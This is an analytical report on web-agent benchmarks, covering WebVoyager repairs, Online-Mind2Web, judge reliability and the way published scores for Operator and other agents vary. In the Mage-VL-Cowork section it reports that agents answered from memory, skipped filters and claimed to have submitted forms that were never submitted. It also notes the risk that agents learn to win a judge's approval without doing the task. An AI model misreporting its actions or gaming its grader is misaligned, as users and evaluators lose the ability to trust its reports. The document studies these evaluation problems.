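More than 75 tasks contain fixed dates. Teams that update them choose different dates, which changes the difficulty because the agent often has to click through a calendar month by month. Reaching the month of a stay 20 days away takes at most one click, while a stay 11 months away can take 11 of the WebVoyager agent's 15 steps.

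The answer to an "open now" task depends on when the test runs. At 10 a.m. in India, where Agent-E's developers ran their test, it is late evening in Texas, and few locksmiths are open unless they offer 24-hour service. The repaired task specifies the hour but not the day, so the answer could still be different on a Sunday.

The fifth flaw is that about 15 percent of the tasks hardly require browsing. One task is to look up the men's 100-metre world record, which a model may know from its training or find with one query. Akkil and colleagues replaced it with a task about Adobe's earnings release for the fourth quarter of 2023, in which the agent has to find the earnings-per-share target for the following quarter.

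The 15 percent is much lower than the 51 percent of sampled tasks that Xue and colleagues' simple search agent completed. That agent could also open one search result and read the page, which is enough for many tasks that a model can't answer from memory. The repaired set therefore probably still contains many tasks that take one search and one click, although the agent must now end on the right site.

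### Differences between test runs

The audit compares 11 published WebVoyager results. It gives the country where the agent ran for only three of them, and how CAPTCHAs were handled for only three. Both can affect the score. For example, Amazon changes its language by region, so Akkil and colleagues recommend running every test from a U.S. IP address.

Agent-E's and Wilbur's developers counted a CAPTCHA as a failure. When H Company tested *Surfer 2*, it tried to avoid CAPTCHAs by switching between proxy servers so that websites saw different addresses. An agent tested this way will probably be blocked less often, even if it is no better at using websites.

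Some teams also edited the tasks. Skyvern, for example, lowered the rating required in a cookie recipe task from five stars to 4.5. According to Akkil and colleagues, finding a five-star recipe often means going through several pages of results, so this change can remove most of the work.

Emergence WebVoyager suggests dropping tasks that become impossible and recalculating everyone's earlier scores without them. This would keep old and new scores comparable, but only for developers who publish their result for each task.

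Graders also differ in what they accept. If the task is to search for the latest preprints on quantum computing, one grader may pass the agent once the search results appear, while another may expect it to name a paper.

Akkil and colleagues advise using human graders until automatic judges are more thoroughly validated. Citing Xue and colleagues, they say that automatic judges for WebVoyager disagree with people on 20 to 40 percent of attempts. In that study, WebVoyager's own method disagreed with people on 18 to 29 percent of attempts, depending on the agent and the judge model, and another method, AgentTrek, disagreed on up to 37 percent.

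Finally, Emergence WebVoyager recommends publishing completion times and a video or full set of screenshots for each attempt, so that outsiders can check the verdicts.

### The repaired task set

Emergence WebVoyager has 535 tasks, 45 for search engines and 35 for each of the other 14 websites. About a tenth of them need deeper reasoning, several stages of navigation or information that changes often. Dates are placeholders such as "20 days from now", and a script fills them in when the tester generates the task list.

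The rules limit what the tester may do during a run:

- A person may step in only to solve a CAPTCHA on a website that the task requires.
- The tester may repeat an attempt only if an outside problem, such as a CAPTCHA or a website outage, clearly caused the failure.
- Mistakes in reasoning or navigation count as failures, and so do bugs in the agent's own software.

These rules are more generous than those of Agent-E's 2024 test. They measure what an agent can do once it has access to a website, so the score will overstate how well the agent works unattended.

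Each task comes with written criteria that list acceptable answers and required actions. Two annotators agreed on 95.9 percent of the verdicts, compared with about 85 percent (kappa 0.70) for any two graders in the original WebVoyager study. If the new figure comes from the Operator run and both annotators passed about 68.6 percent of attempts, they would have agreed on 57 percent by chance, so kappa would be (0.959 − 0.569) / (1 − 0.569), or about 0.90. Clearer criteria probably explain much of the improvement, though the two studies also graded different agents. The annotators applied the criteria consistently, but a user might still disagree with the criteria.

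### Operator on the repaired tasks

Operator completed 367 of the 535 tasks. Miller's formula gives a standard error of 2.0 percentage points and a 95 percent confidence interval of about 65 to 73 percent.

Operator's success rate ranged from 100 percent on Apple to 35 percent on Booking. With only 35 tasks per site, the Booking score has a standard error of about eight points, but the gap between the two sites is far too large to be due to chance. Booking tasks often combine dates with several filters, and Operator's most common errors on Online-Mind2Web were wrong or missing filters and sorting.

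Attempts took between 29 and 1,370 seconds (almost 23 minutes). Operator generally took longer on tasks it failed than on those it completed, and the success rate doesn't measure how long users wait.

### Three scores for Operator

Operator now had three very different scores from live tests, all apparently within a few months.

| | OpenAI | Akkil and colleagues | Xue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
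| Success rate | 87% | 68.6% | 61.3% |
| Standard error | 1.4 points | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |
| Tasks | 608 original WebVoyager tasks | 535 repaired tasks | 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks |
| Websites | 15 | 14, plus search engines | 136 |
| Judge | GPT-4o | people, with criteria for each task | people |
| Limits on where it works | none reported | must complete the task on the named site | starts on the site, no Google Search |
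| CAPTCHAs | no rule reported | a person may solve them | sites with strong bot protection left out |
| Time of test | by January 2025 | probably spring 2025 | by early April 2025 |

The drop from 87 to 68.6 percent is 18.4 points with a standard error of 2.4, which is too large to be due to chance. The difference between the two lower scores is much less certain, at 7.3 points with a standard error of 3.5 and a 95 percent interval of about 0.5 to 14 points.

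The model may also have changed. VentureBeat's *OpenAI updates Operator to o3* (2025) reports that OpenAI switched Operator from a model based on GPT-4o to one based on o3 on May 23, 2025. Xue and colleagues had already published by then. Akkil and colleagues don't give the date of their test, but their example of a filled-in task has a check-in date of May 20, 2025, so the script ran on April 30. They probably tested the older model, unless they generated the final task list later.

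The published figures put limits on the effects of some of the other differences.

**Removed tasks.** Counting OpenAI's 35 removed tasks as failures lowers its score to 82.3 percent, so the removal accounts for less than five points.

**New tasks.** If the harder tenth of the repaired set consists of the new tasks, about 481 of the 535 tasks are originals, and 162 originals are gone. At 87 percent, Operator would have completed about 559 of the original 643. Suppose it had completed all 162 dropped tasks and failed every new one. Its score on the repaired set would then be

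(559 − 162) / 535 ≈ 0.74

Changing the mix of tasks could therefore account for at most about 13 of the 18 points. The real effect must be much smaller, because Operator surely failed some of the dropped tasks and completed some of the new ones.

The judge's effect is harder to bound. When Xue and colleagues applied WebVoyager's judging method with GPT-4o to Operator's attempts on Online-Mind2Web, the judge's verdicts differed from human verdicts on 23.3 percent of them. If the judge had wrongly passed all of these attempts, it would have given Operator 84.6 percent instead of the human score of 61.3, so a lenient judge could explain nearly the whole gap between the highest and lowest scores. But the judge probably wrongly failed some attempts, which would reduce the effect.

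Other evidence on the judge is mixed. The stricter verifier by Rosset and colleagues lowered GPT-5's WebVoyager score by about 20 points, roughly as much as Operator's score fell, but it also rejects some good attempts. The error rates in the original WebVoyager paper, however, imply that GPT-4V would slightly underrate an agent as strong as Operator.

No published experiment isolates the effect of requiring a particular website. Akkil and colleagues could have measured it by running Operator on the same tasks with and without that requirement, but they report no such test. They also don't report running WebVoyager's automatic judge on their recordings of Operator, which would have measured the judge's effect.

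The repairs may not be the main cause of the drop. *WebHarbor* (2026), a paper on replicas of websites, gives a fourth figure, a WebVoyager score of 70.9 percent for the preview version of OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, the model behind Operator. The score comes from an earlier paper and excludes invalid attempts. If it is reliable, the model scored about 70 percent even on the unrepaired benchmark, and OpenAI's own setup or judge may explain much of its 87 percent. But *WebHarbor* doesn't say when the test took place, and the model may not have had Operator's browser or its 200 steps.

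The same table lists the model at 58.3 percent on Online-Mind2Web. Xue and colleagues reported the same score for Operator, using WebJudge with o4-mini, so the table probably repeats their result.

### Emergence AI's interest in the result

Emergence AI sells its own web agents, so it benefits if a competitor's score looks inflated. Emergence AI's *Our Agent-E SOTA Results on the WebVoyager Benchmark* promoted Agent-E as better than other leading agents. Three of the audit's five authors also worked on the Agent-E paper.

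The audit doesn't include a run of Agent-E on the repaired tasks, so Agent-E's 73.2 percent on the original benchmark isn't directly comparable with Operator's 68.6 percent on the new one. On Online-Mind2Web, where both agents ran under the same rules, Operator scored more than twice as high as Agent-E.

The audit's comparison table also marks Operator's evaluation method as unknown. This omission weakens the audit's argument, because OpenAI's technical note shows that the 87 percent came from the kind of automatic judge that Akkil and colleagues warn against.

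In the audit's favour, the benchmark and the grading tool are public, so a competitor can repeat the test.

### Little use so far

OpenAI doesn't appear to have replied to the audit, and no other team appears to have reported a score on the 535 tasks. Steel.dev links to the audit from its WebVoyager leaderboard but still lists Operator at 87 percent. *RMSWeb* (August 2026), a paper on training web agents, uses Browser Use's list of 588 tasks with updated dates. The paper describes the other 55 as outdated and impossible to repair by changing dates, while Akkil and colleagues say many of them were only difficult.

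Habit and the time needed for human grading probably both discourage developers from switching to the repaired set. Scores on it can't be compared with the dozens of existing WebVoyager scores. At one minute per attempt, the figure from the original WebVoyager paper, two graders would need a combined 18 hours or so to grade each run of 535 tasks.

### Replacing the live websites

Even well-worded tasks can become outdated when websites change. The *WebHarbor* team found in its experiments that site changes had made 22 percent of WebVoyager's 643 tasks outdated, or about 141. OpenAI had removed only 35 in January 2025. The *WebHarbor* team built working replicas of all 15 WebVoyager sites and 138 others, so the test can run in a sandbox instead of on live sites.

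Four agents scored 4.4 to 18.8 points higher on the replicas of the WebVoyager sites than on the live benchmark, and their ranking stayed the same. The team attributes the higher scores to fewer blocked or outdated pages.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues at Microsoft obtained the opposite result in *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026). They extended the *WebHarbor* replicas to support all 643 tasks, creating WebVoyager-Static. It checks whether the agent opened the necessary pages, used the required controls and gave the right answer. If the task changes something on the site, such as the contents of a shopping cart, it also checks the database. Five models scored 12.8 to 33.1 points lower on this test than in their developers' live tests.

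The Microsoft team then examined the attempts and found that agents answered from memory or from a search snippet, skipped filters, and reported submitting forms when the database had not changed. They blame the live judge for accepting such answers, which they say sees only the final screenshot. WebVoyager's published script sends the judge up to 15 screenshots, so this criticism applies only to some versions of the judge.

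A drawback of the stricter checks is that WebVoyager-Static fails an agent that gives the right answer without opening the required page. This makes sense in a test of browsing, but a user who only wanted the answer would be satisfied.

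## WebVoyager scores since 2025, in products and open models

OpenAI's 87 percent for Operator was among the best WebVoyager scores in January 2025. By October 2026 it was tied for tenth among the 22 systems on Steel.dev's leaderboard. The top systems combine large commercial models and have reported scores of 94 to 99 percent. Research groups also test small agents built on open-weight models, which anyone can download, and report scores of 73 to 89 percent. Nearly all of these groups use their own edits of the original 643 tasks instead of Akkil and colleagues' repaired set.

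### Close to 100 percent

| System | Reported | Score | Tasks counted | Models that run the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | July 2025 | 93.9% | 590 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Surfer 2 | October 2025 | 97.1% | 590 | o3, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1, Holo1.5-7B |
| Alumnium | March 2026 | 98.5% | – | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 nano |
| browser-control | June 2026 | 99.19% | 615 | Claude Fable 5 |
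| browser-control | June 2026 | 90.41% | 615 | Claude Opus 4.8 |

H Company reports its own score of 97.1 percent in *Surfer 2*, using Magnitude's list of 590 tasks, and gives Magnitude's 93.9 percent as the previous best. The other three rows come from Steel.dev, which marks both browser-control results as self-reported.

If every removed task counts as a failure, Magnitude completed 86.2 percent of the full 643 tasks, Surfer 2 completed 89.1 percent, and browser-control with Claude Fable 5 completed 94.9 percent. The ranking stays the same, so the rise in scores since early 2025 doesn't come from task removal.

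The two browser-control rows show how much the score depends on the model: in largely the same harness, Claude Fable 5 completed 610 tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 556. The Opus run also used model-specific instructions with 47 prompt edits. If the developer wrote those edits after seeing which tasks failed, the Opus score of 90.41 percent partly reflects tuning to the test tasks.

Scores this high also depend on the judge. In the original WebVoyager study, GPT-4V failed about 11 percent of the attempts that people had passed. At that error rate, a perfect agent would score only about 89 percent. Surfer 2 was judged by a majority of three GPT-4o verdicts, Alumnium by GPT-5 and browser-control by GPT-5.5. These judges must reject good attempts less often, either because they are more accurate or because they are more lenient, and the success rates don't show which. H Company estimates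 that model judges are wrong 5 to 10 percent of the time, and its own agent scored 97.1 percent. Differences between 97 and 99 percent are therefore too small to interpret.

### How Surfer 2 works

Surfer 2 divides the work among four models. OpenAI's o3 plans the task and splits it into subtasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carries out each subtask, choosing the next click or keystroke based on a screenshot. Holo1.5-7B, a small model from H Company, turns a description such as "blue submit button" into screen coordinates. When Claude proposes an answer, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 checks it against the task, the agent's reasoning and actions, and the latest screenshots. If GPT-4.1 rejects the answer, Claude receives its comments and continues working.

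The planner can take up to 20 steps and Claude up to 50 per subtask, so one task could in principle take almost 1,000 browser steps, five times Operator's limit. H Company says the planner alone can cost $1 to $5 on a complex task.

The internal retries are a legitimate part of the product, because the validator has no access to the benchmark's verdict and the user still gets a single answer. But the 97.1 percent measures how often the whole system succeeds after checking and correcting itself, not how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 gets the answer right the first time.

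H Company estimates that validation catches 15 to 20 percent of errors across its tests. If it caught a fifth of the wrong answers on WebVoyager and Claude then corrected them all, it would have cut the failure rate from about 3.6 percent to 2.9 percent. By this estimate, most of the score comes from the models and the long step limit. Replacing Holo1.5-7B with another small model for locating elements lowered the score to 94.7 percent, a loss of about 14 tasks.

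The validator, GPT-4.1, also resembles the benchmark's judge, GPT-4o. Both are OpenAI models that read the agent's answer and its last few screenshots. GPT-4o is probably more likely to accept an answer that GPT-4.1 has accepted, even if it is wrong, so the retries may raise the score by more than they raise the number of correct answers.

### Several attempts per task

H Company also reports 100 percent at "pass@10", which counts a task as complete if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. *MolmoWeb* (Gupta, Wolters and colleagues, 2026), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, reports a similar measure for an open eight-billion-parameter agent, which scored 78.2 percent with one attempt per task and 94.7 percent with four.

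To estimate the result of k attempts, they ran each task m times and counted the successful runs, c. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. They used five runs. A task with one success out of five counts as 0.2 at pass@1 and 0.8 at pass@4. A task with two successes counts in full at pass@4, because any four of the five runs include at least one success.

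With four attempts per task, the success rate (pass@4) was 94.7 percent, so at most 5.3 percent of the tasks failed in all five runs. The rate would have been 99.8 percent if every task had the same 78.2 percent chance of success, but the failures were concentrated in certain tasks.

*MolmoWeb* describes pass@4 as running several agents and selecting the best result, but the benchmark's judge makes that selection. A user given four different answers would have to work out which one was right.

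Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to pass a failed attempt by mistake. In the original study, GPT-4V passed about 20 percent of failed attempts. If a judge made such errors independently on each run, a task the agent always fails would have a 59 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of passing at least once in four attempts. Real errors on the same task are probably related, which makes the effect smaller, but these mistakes can only raise the score.

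Several short attempts can still score higher than one long attempt with a similar total step limit. The same model scored 86.2 percent with three runs of up to 30 steps each, and 78.2 percent with one run of up to 100 steps.

### Small open-weight agents

*Fara-7B* (2025) introduced Microsoft's small web agent and a test procedure that others later followed. The team removed about 48 WebVoyager tasks as impossible and updated the dates in another 50. It ran the remaining tasks three times each, with GPT-4o as the judge and a limit of 100 steps, and averaged the results. The team restarted an attempt up to five times if the browser crashed or a page failed to load, but never repeated one that the agent had finished and got wrong.

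Unlike pass@k, these restarts depend on a technical fault rather than the verdict, but they still remove failures that a user would experience.

| Agent | Score | Tasks | Runs averaged | When a site or browser failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B (November 2025) | 73.5% | about 595 | 3 | up to five restarts |
| MolmoWeb-8B (April 2026) | 78.2% | Fara-7B's list | 3 to 5 | up to ten restarts |
| Fara1.5-9B (June 2026) | 86.6% | Fara-7B's procedure, dates updated | 3 | second pass for blocked tasks |
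| RMSWeb, 8B (August 2026) | 86.4% | 588 | 3 | separate pass for Cambridge Dictionary |

*Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for three sizes of Fara1.5, the successor to Fara-7B: 80.8 percent with four billion parameters, 86.6 percent with nine billion and 89.3 percent with 27 billion. The models are trained to stop and ask the user before sensitive steps. No user is present during a test, so the harness replies to each question with a fixed message telling the agent to continue without inventing information or taking an irreversible step. OpenAI didn't report any such arrangement for Operator.

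*RMSWeb* reports its models' scores before and after training, all in the same harness. Training raised the eight-billion-parameter model from 51.1 to 86.4 percent and the 32-billion-parameter model from 75.7 to 87.6 percent. The remaining 1.2-point gap is too small to rank them, and it suggests that the benchmark has few tasks left that separate good models.

Settings unrelated to training can also change a score by several points. With a limit of 30 steps, the MolmoWeb model scored 61.4 percent when it always chose its most likely output, partly because it kept repeating failed actions. It scored 68.5 percent with the same limit when its choices included some randomness.

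### Training on the benchmark's websites

WebVoyager has only 15 websites, so a developer can easily train an agent on them without copying any of the tasks. To test whether practice on copies of websites carries over to the real ones, Awadallah and colleagues built replicas of Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub and trained a model on tasks in the replicas. On the real sites, it completed 83.4 percent of the WebVoyager tasks, compared with 73.4 percent for a version trained on unrelated sites. The practice did carry over, but the result also means that a ten-point lead on these sites may come from familiarity with them.

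Gupta and colleagues drew some of their training tasks from sites used in benchmarks. They also ran the WebVoyager judge on the computer-generated training runs and kept only those that it passed. Their model therefore also learned from any failed runs that the judge passed by mistake.

RMSWeb's developers compared the wording of their training tasks with WebVoyager's and found no matches. This rules out copied tasks, but the agent may still have trained on the same sites. The *WebHarbor* team, which trains agents on website replicas, left all 15 WebVoyager sites out of its training set.

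### Stricter grading of the open models

Microsoft asked Browserbase, which hosted its test browsers, to have people grade a new set of Fara-7B runs on the same filtered tasks. The graders put its success rate at 62 percent, 11.5 points below the automatic score. The other models in that check also scored lower with human graders than with automatic grading.

The gaps are larger on WebVoyager-Static, the version on replicas that also checks which pages the agent opened and what it changed. *Mage-VL-Cowork* compares the results, in percent, with each developer's own live score:

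| Agent | Live, developer's score | WebVoyager-Static | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fara1.5-4B | 80.8 | 68.0 | 12.8 |
| MolmoWeb-8B | 78.2 | 46.8 | 31.4 |
| MolmoWeb-4B | 75.2 | 42.6 | 32.6 |
| OpenWebRL-4B | 74.1 | 47.1 | 27.0 |
| Fara-7B | 73.5 | 40.4 | 33.1 |

The ranking hardly changes, but the gaps between agents do. Fara1.5-4B led MolmoWeb-8B by 2.6 points on the live sites and by 21.2 here. The training data may be one reason. Microsoft filtered the runs used to train Fara1.5 with the Universal Verifier, the strict judge by Rosset and colleagues, while MolmoWeb's runs had to pass only the lenient WebVoyager judge. However, Fara-7B was also trained on runs that had passed several of Microsoft's own judges, and its score dropped the most.

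The Mage-VL-Cowork team's own model completed 58.6 percent of these tasks. It probably benefited from the format, because the team also used website replicas to generate training tasks.

The papers describe the standard WebVoyager judge differently. *Fara-7B* describes it as reading all the screenshots but not the agent's final answer, while *Mage-VL-Cowork* describes it as reading only the last screenshot. Neither description matches the published script, so two teams that both report using the official judge may have used different ones.

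### OpenAI's model at 70.9 percent

The 70.9 percent for OpenAI's model that appears in several later papers comes from *Fara-7B*. The Microsoft team ran OpenAI's model as a baseline in its own harness, and the conditions differed from OpenAI's in several ways:

| | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Date | by January 2025 | October and November 2025 |
| Model | the model in Operator | computer-use-preview, the version for developers |
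| Browser | Operator's own | hosted by Browserbase |
| Tasks | 608 | about 595 |
| Step limit | 200 | 100 |
| Runs | 1 | average of 3 |
| Judge | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Success rate | 87.0% | 70.9% |

The 16-point gap has a standard error of about 2.3, so chance can't explain it, but a difference between the two models might. Steel.dev distinguishes Operator's original model from the later developer version, which has a snapshot dated March 2025, and warns against treating them as the same.

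The 100-step limit probably contributed too. OpenAI's model averaged 38 actions per task, with a standard deviation of 34, so some attempts probably reached it. The model may also have lost some tasks by stopping to ask for confirmation, since Microsoft didn't repeat attempts that an agent ended itself.

Microsoft had an interest in a low score for OpenAI's much larger system, since it puts Fara-7B slightly ahead at 73.5 percent. But its procedure didn't give every OpenAI model a low score. In the same test, a simple agent scored 90.6 percent with GPT-5 and 65.1 percent with GPT-4o. Browser Use had reported 89.1 percent with GPT-4o a year earlier, using its own harness and grading.

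In this test, Fara-7B cost about 2.5 cents per task, the GPT-5 agent 32 cents and OpenAI's computer-use model 91 cents.

Later papers choose between the two OpenAI figures, which are 16 points apart. *MolmoWeb* and *RMSWeb* give 70.9 percent for the developer version, while Awadallah and colleagues use OpenAI's own figure of 87.0 percent for Operator. That choice puts Microsoft's Fara1.5-9B, at 86.6 percent, just behind OpenAI instead of far ahead.

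### Four agents tested together

In May 2026 the evaluation lab Mersault tested four commercial agents under the same conditions. TinyFish, the maker of one of them, paid for the test and published the results, in which its own agent came first. According to Le's *#1 on WebVoyager*, Mersault used 641 of the 643 tasks and updated 101 whose reference answers were out of date. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet where the product allowed a choice of model, and GPT-4o graded them.

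The scores in the table are Mersault's. The other columns are calculated from the percentages in the post and count tasks.

| Agent | Score | Failed tasks | Blocked, crashed or timed out | Reached the page but answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyFish | 91.1% | 57 | 43 | 14 |
| Browser Use | 88.3% | 75 | 3 | 66 |
| Smooth | 86.6% | 86 | 22 | 62 |
| Notte | 84.2% | 101 | 80 | 21 |

TinyFish leads Browser Use by 2.8 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.7 if the two results are independent, so the lead could be luck. Its 6.9-point lead over Notte is too large to be luck.

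The types of failure are more informative about the products than the ranking is. Browser Use was rarely blocked but gave 66 wrong answers. Le argues that TinyFish's failures are easier to fix, because a company can find a technical way around a blocked page but can't patch poor comprehension. The post says that 72 to 88 percent of the competitors' failures were reasoning errors. That is true of Browser Use and Smooth, but the post's own table gives 21 percent for Notte, less than TinyFish's 25 percent.

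If all four agents ran on the same model, the differences in wrong answers must come from the harnesses, for example how much of each page they pass to the model. The phrase "where selectable" means some agents may have used another model.

The test's score of 88.3 percent is close to the 89.1 percent that Browser Use reported in 2024, which partly supports the earlier result. But the newer run had a much stronger model available, so the older score may have been too high. Steel.dev lists Notte at 86.2 percent, from 30 tasks run eight times, with the agent reporting whether it had succeeded. A model judge gave the same company's agent 79.0 percent. Mersault's score of 84.2 percent falls between the two and comes from over 20 times as many tasks.

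### Who still reports WebVoyager

The leading American laboratories have largely stopped reporting WebVoyager scores. OpenAI's newest entry on the leaderboard is Operator, from January 2025, and Google's is Project Mariner. The entries that use Claude models come from developers other than Anthropic. LLM Reference, an online index of benchmark results, also lists a score for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use from October 2025, with Google's caution that results from different laboratories are hard to compare.

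Some Chinese companies still publish WebVoyager scores. Z.ai reported 88.5 percent for GLM-5V-Turbo in April 2026. In August, Alibaba reported 80.6 percent for a 27-billion-parameter agent, and Steel.dev lists that score as covering the 643-task benchmark. Fara1.5-27B scored 89.3 percent, but if that score comes from 595 tasks, counting all 48 removed tasks as failures would lower it to 82.6 percent. Alibaba used the same family of judges to reward its agent in training and to score it afterwards, which could teach the agent to get the judge's approval without completing the task. People who checked 500 attempts agreed with the judge on 96.4 percent of them.

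Researchers who train agents still use WebVoyager most regularly. In September 2026 the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* removed about 48 tasks and updated about 50, as Microsoft had done a year earlier. The two newest papers, *Mage-VL-Cowork* in October and *WebHarbor* in November, run the tasks on replicas of the websites.

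## Online-Mind2Web scores since 2025

When Xue and colleagues released Online-Mind2Web in April 2025, Operator had the highest score, completing 61.3 percent of the 300 live tasks. Four of the other five agents scored near 30 percent. By mid-2026, agents had scored above 97 percent with human graders. As on WebVoyager, most scores in between come from different harnesses and judges. But Online-Mind2Web has an official leaderboard with rules and paid human reviewers, so some of its scores are easier to check.

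### The same models in two harnesses

The largest comparison by researchers rather than companies is on Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard. In 2025, Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on all 300 tasks, with three of the models at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 12 configurations. They ran all 12 once in the Browser-Use harness and ten of them once in SeeAct. The table gives success rates in percent, from the leaderboard's pages on *SeeAct* and *Browser-Use*.

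| Model | SeeAct | Browser-Use | Browser-Use's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3 | 32.0 | −10.3 |
| o3 | 39.0 | 29.0 | −10.0 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 32.0 | 20.0 | −12.0 |
| o4-mini, low effort | 31.7 | 18.3 | −13.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.3 | 36.3 | +6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7 | 40.0 | +3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, high effort | 36.7 | 39.3 | +2.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3 | 38.3 | +10.0 |
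| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high effort | 30.3 | 39.3 | +9.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.7 | 29.0 | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | – | 32.3 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | – | 25.3 | – |

GPT-5 ranked first of 10 in SeeAct and seventh of 12 in Browser-Use. Over the 10 configurations that ran in both, the two harnesses averaged almost the same, 33.4 and 32.2 percent, so neither is clearly better. With more reasoning, the score changed by two points or less in the six cases where the same model ran in the same harness at both levels.

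OpenAI's models do better in SeeAct, except for GPT-4.1, the only one in the table that doesn't reason at length before answering. The trouble may therefore lie in how Browser-Use handled OpenAI's reasoning models. Kapoor and colleagues report that OpenAI had removed a setting from o3 and o4-mini that many harnesses relied on, and that their tests used an older OpenAI interface than the company recommends. If that is the cause, GPT-5's ten-point gap comes from a software mismatch that a later version could fix.

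The best runs in the two harnesses differ by seven tasks (127 for GPT-5 in SeeAct, 120 for Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use), which could easily be luck. The Claude run's reported cost was $1,577, about nine times the GPT-5 run's $171, but that ratio has become less certain since the paper. According to an October 5, 2026 note on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the software counted some model responses twice, which doubled the reported cost of some models but not others. Princeton hasn't yet recalculated the figures. If only the Claude run was affected, it cost 4.6 times as much as the GPT-5 run. If only the GPT-5 run was affected, the Claude run cost 18 times as much. The leaderboard also lists $215 for DeepSeek V3 in Browser-Use, while its *Browser-Use* page lists $37, a gap too large for double counting to explain.

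Few outsiders test agents on this benchmark because it is expensive. The listed costs of the 22 runs are rough, but they add up to about $9,900, a quarter of the roughly $40,000 that Kapoor and colleagues spent on nine benchmarks. They left out Claude Opus 4.1 because they expected it to cost about $20,000, twice as much as all the other runs together. The cheapest run, Gemini 2.0 Flash in SeeAct, cost $5 and completed 80 tasks.

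The newest model in the table dates from August 2025. Princeton has stopped adding models to the leaderboard while its team works on measuring how reliable agents are, so the comparison doesn't include scores from 2026.

### Gemini 2.5 Computer Use on both benchmarks

Google released Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a model trained to operate a browser from screenshots, in October 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025) reports a score of 69.0 percent on Online-Mind2Web. Google DeepMind switched off the model's "search" and "navigate" actions to comply with the benchmark's rules and gave it one attempt per task. Three people judged each attempt by majority vote, and the benchmark's makers checked the verdicts.

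The WebVoyager test used the same kind of human grading, but Google DeepMind moved old dates into the future and removed the tasks that were still impossible, leaving 559 of the 643. The model scored 88.9 percent on those tasks.

Browserbase, which hosts browsers for agents, also tested the model and three competitors. It gave every model the same time limits and the same number of steps (50 on Online-Mind2Web, 75 on WebVoyager), and people graded the results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) lists these results next to the published scores.

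| Model | Online-Mind2Web, published | Online-Mind2Web, Browserbase | WebVoyager, published | WebVoyager, Browserbase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0 | 65.7 | 88.9 | 79.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 61.0 | – | 69.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.0 | – | 71.4 |
| OpenAI's computer-use model | 61.3 (Operator) | 44.3 | 87.0 (Operator) | 61.0 |

Gemini's two Online-Mind2Web scores are 3.3 points apart, well within chance. Chance doesn't explain the nine-point gap on WebVoyager, but a difference in task lists would. Browserbase's *Training & evaluating browser agents* announces 3,772 published, human-checked evaluations, which is exactly four models times 943 tasks (300 from Online-Mind2Web and all 643 from WebVoyager). Browserbase therefore seems to have kept the WebVoyager tasks that Google removed.

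Google's model completed about 497 of its 559 tasks. With the 84 removed tasks included, its score would be 77.3 percent if it failed them all and 90.4 percent if it completed them all. Browserbase's 79.9 percent is within that range, so task removal alone could account for the whole gap between the two companies' scores.

In Browserbase's test, OpenAI's model scored 17 points below Operator's published result on Online-Mind2Web and 26 points below it on WebVoyager. Browserbase used the developer version and a fairly low step limit, as Microsoft did in its test of the same model, and either may have lowered the scores. Browserbase wasn't neutral, because it had helped Google DeepMind train and test the Gemini model, but it published the record of every attempt.

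### Navigator and the strictness of WebJudge

In November 2025 the startup Yutori released Navigator, an agent whose model, n1, works from screenshots. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator* (2025) reports that graders from Halluminate, a company that also built a benchmark with Yutori, passed 78.7 percent of the attempts on Online-Mind2Web, while WebJudge passed 64.7 percent.

If both verdicts cover the same run, people passed 236 attempts and WebJudge passed 194. WebJudge must then have failed at least 42 attempts that people accepted. The difference has grown as agents have improved:

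| Agent | People | WebJudge | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3 | 58.3 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0 | 57.3 | 11.7 |
| Navigator n1 | 78.7 | 64.7 | 14.0 |

Part of this is expected, because a strict judge has more good attempts to reject when an agent succeeds more often. But it means WebJudge scores show much less progress than human scores do. From Operator to Navigator n1, the score rose 17 points with human graders and six with WebJudge.

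Rankings also differ between judges. Yutori ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own browsers, and WebJudge scored it at 59.3 percent, two points above Gemini. In Browserbase's human-graded test, Claude scored almost 11 points below Gemini.

Yutori's third kind of evidence comes from its own product, which monitors websites for users. People compared two agents' results for the same request and chose the better result. Navigator won 79.4 percent of the comparisons with Gemini but only 53.4 percent of those with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yutori concluded that earlier benchmark tests had probably underrated Claude. A monitoring product mostly needs an agent to find information and report it correctly, while Online-Mind2Web rewards precise use of filters and forms, so an agent can be better at one than the other.

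### The official leaderboard

The OSU NLP Group's *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard* has separate tables for automatic and human grading. Its rules forbid starting from Google and using the tasks as training data. They also require using o4-mini as the judge and removing the agent's own statements from the record.

The group has also handed human grading to Careerflow, a company that supplies human reviewers. Kohli (2026) announced the arrangement on July 1 in *Careerflow is now the official human evaluation partner for Online Mind2Web*. Developers now submit both a WebJudge result and a human one. At least two reviewers judge each attempt independently, and a further check settles disagreements.

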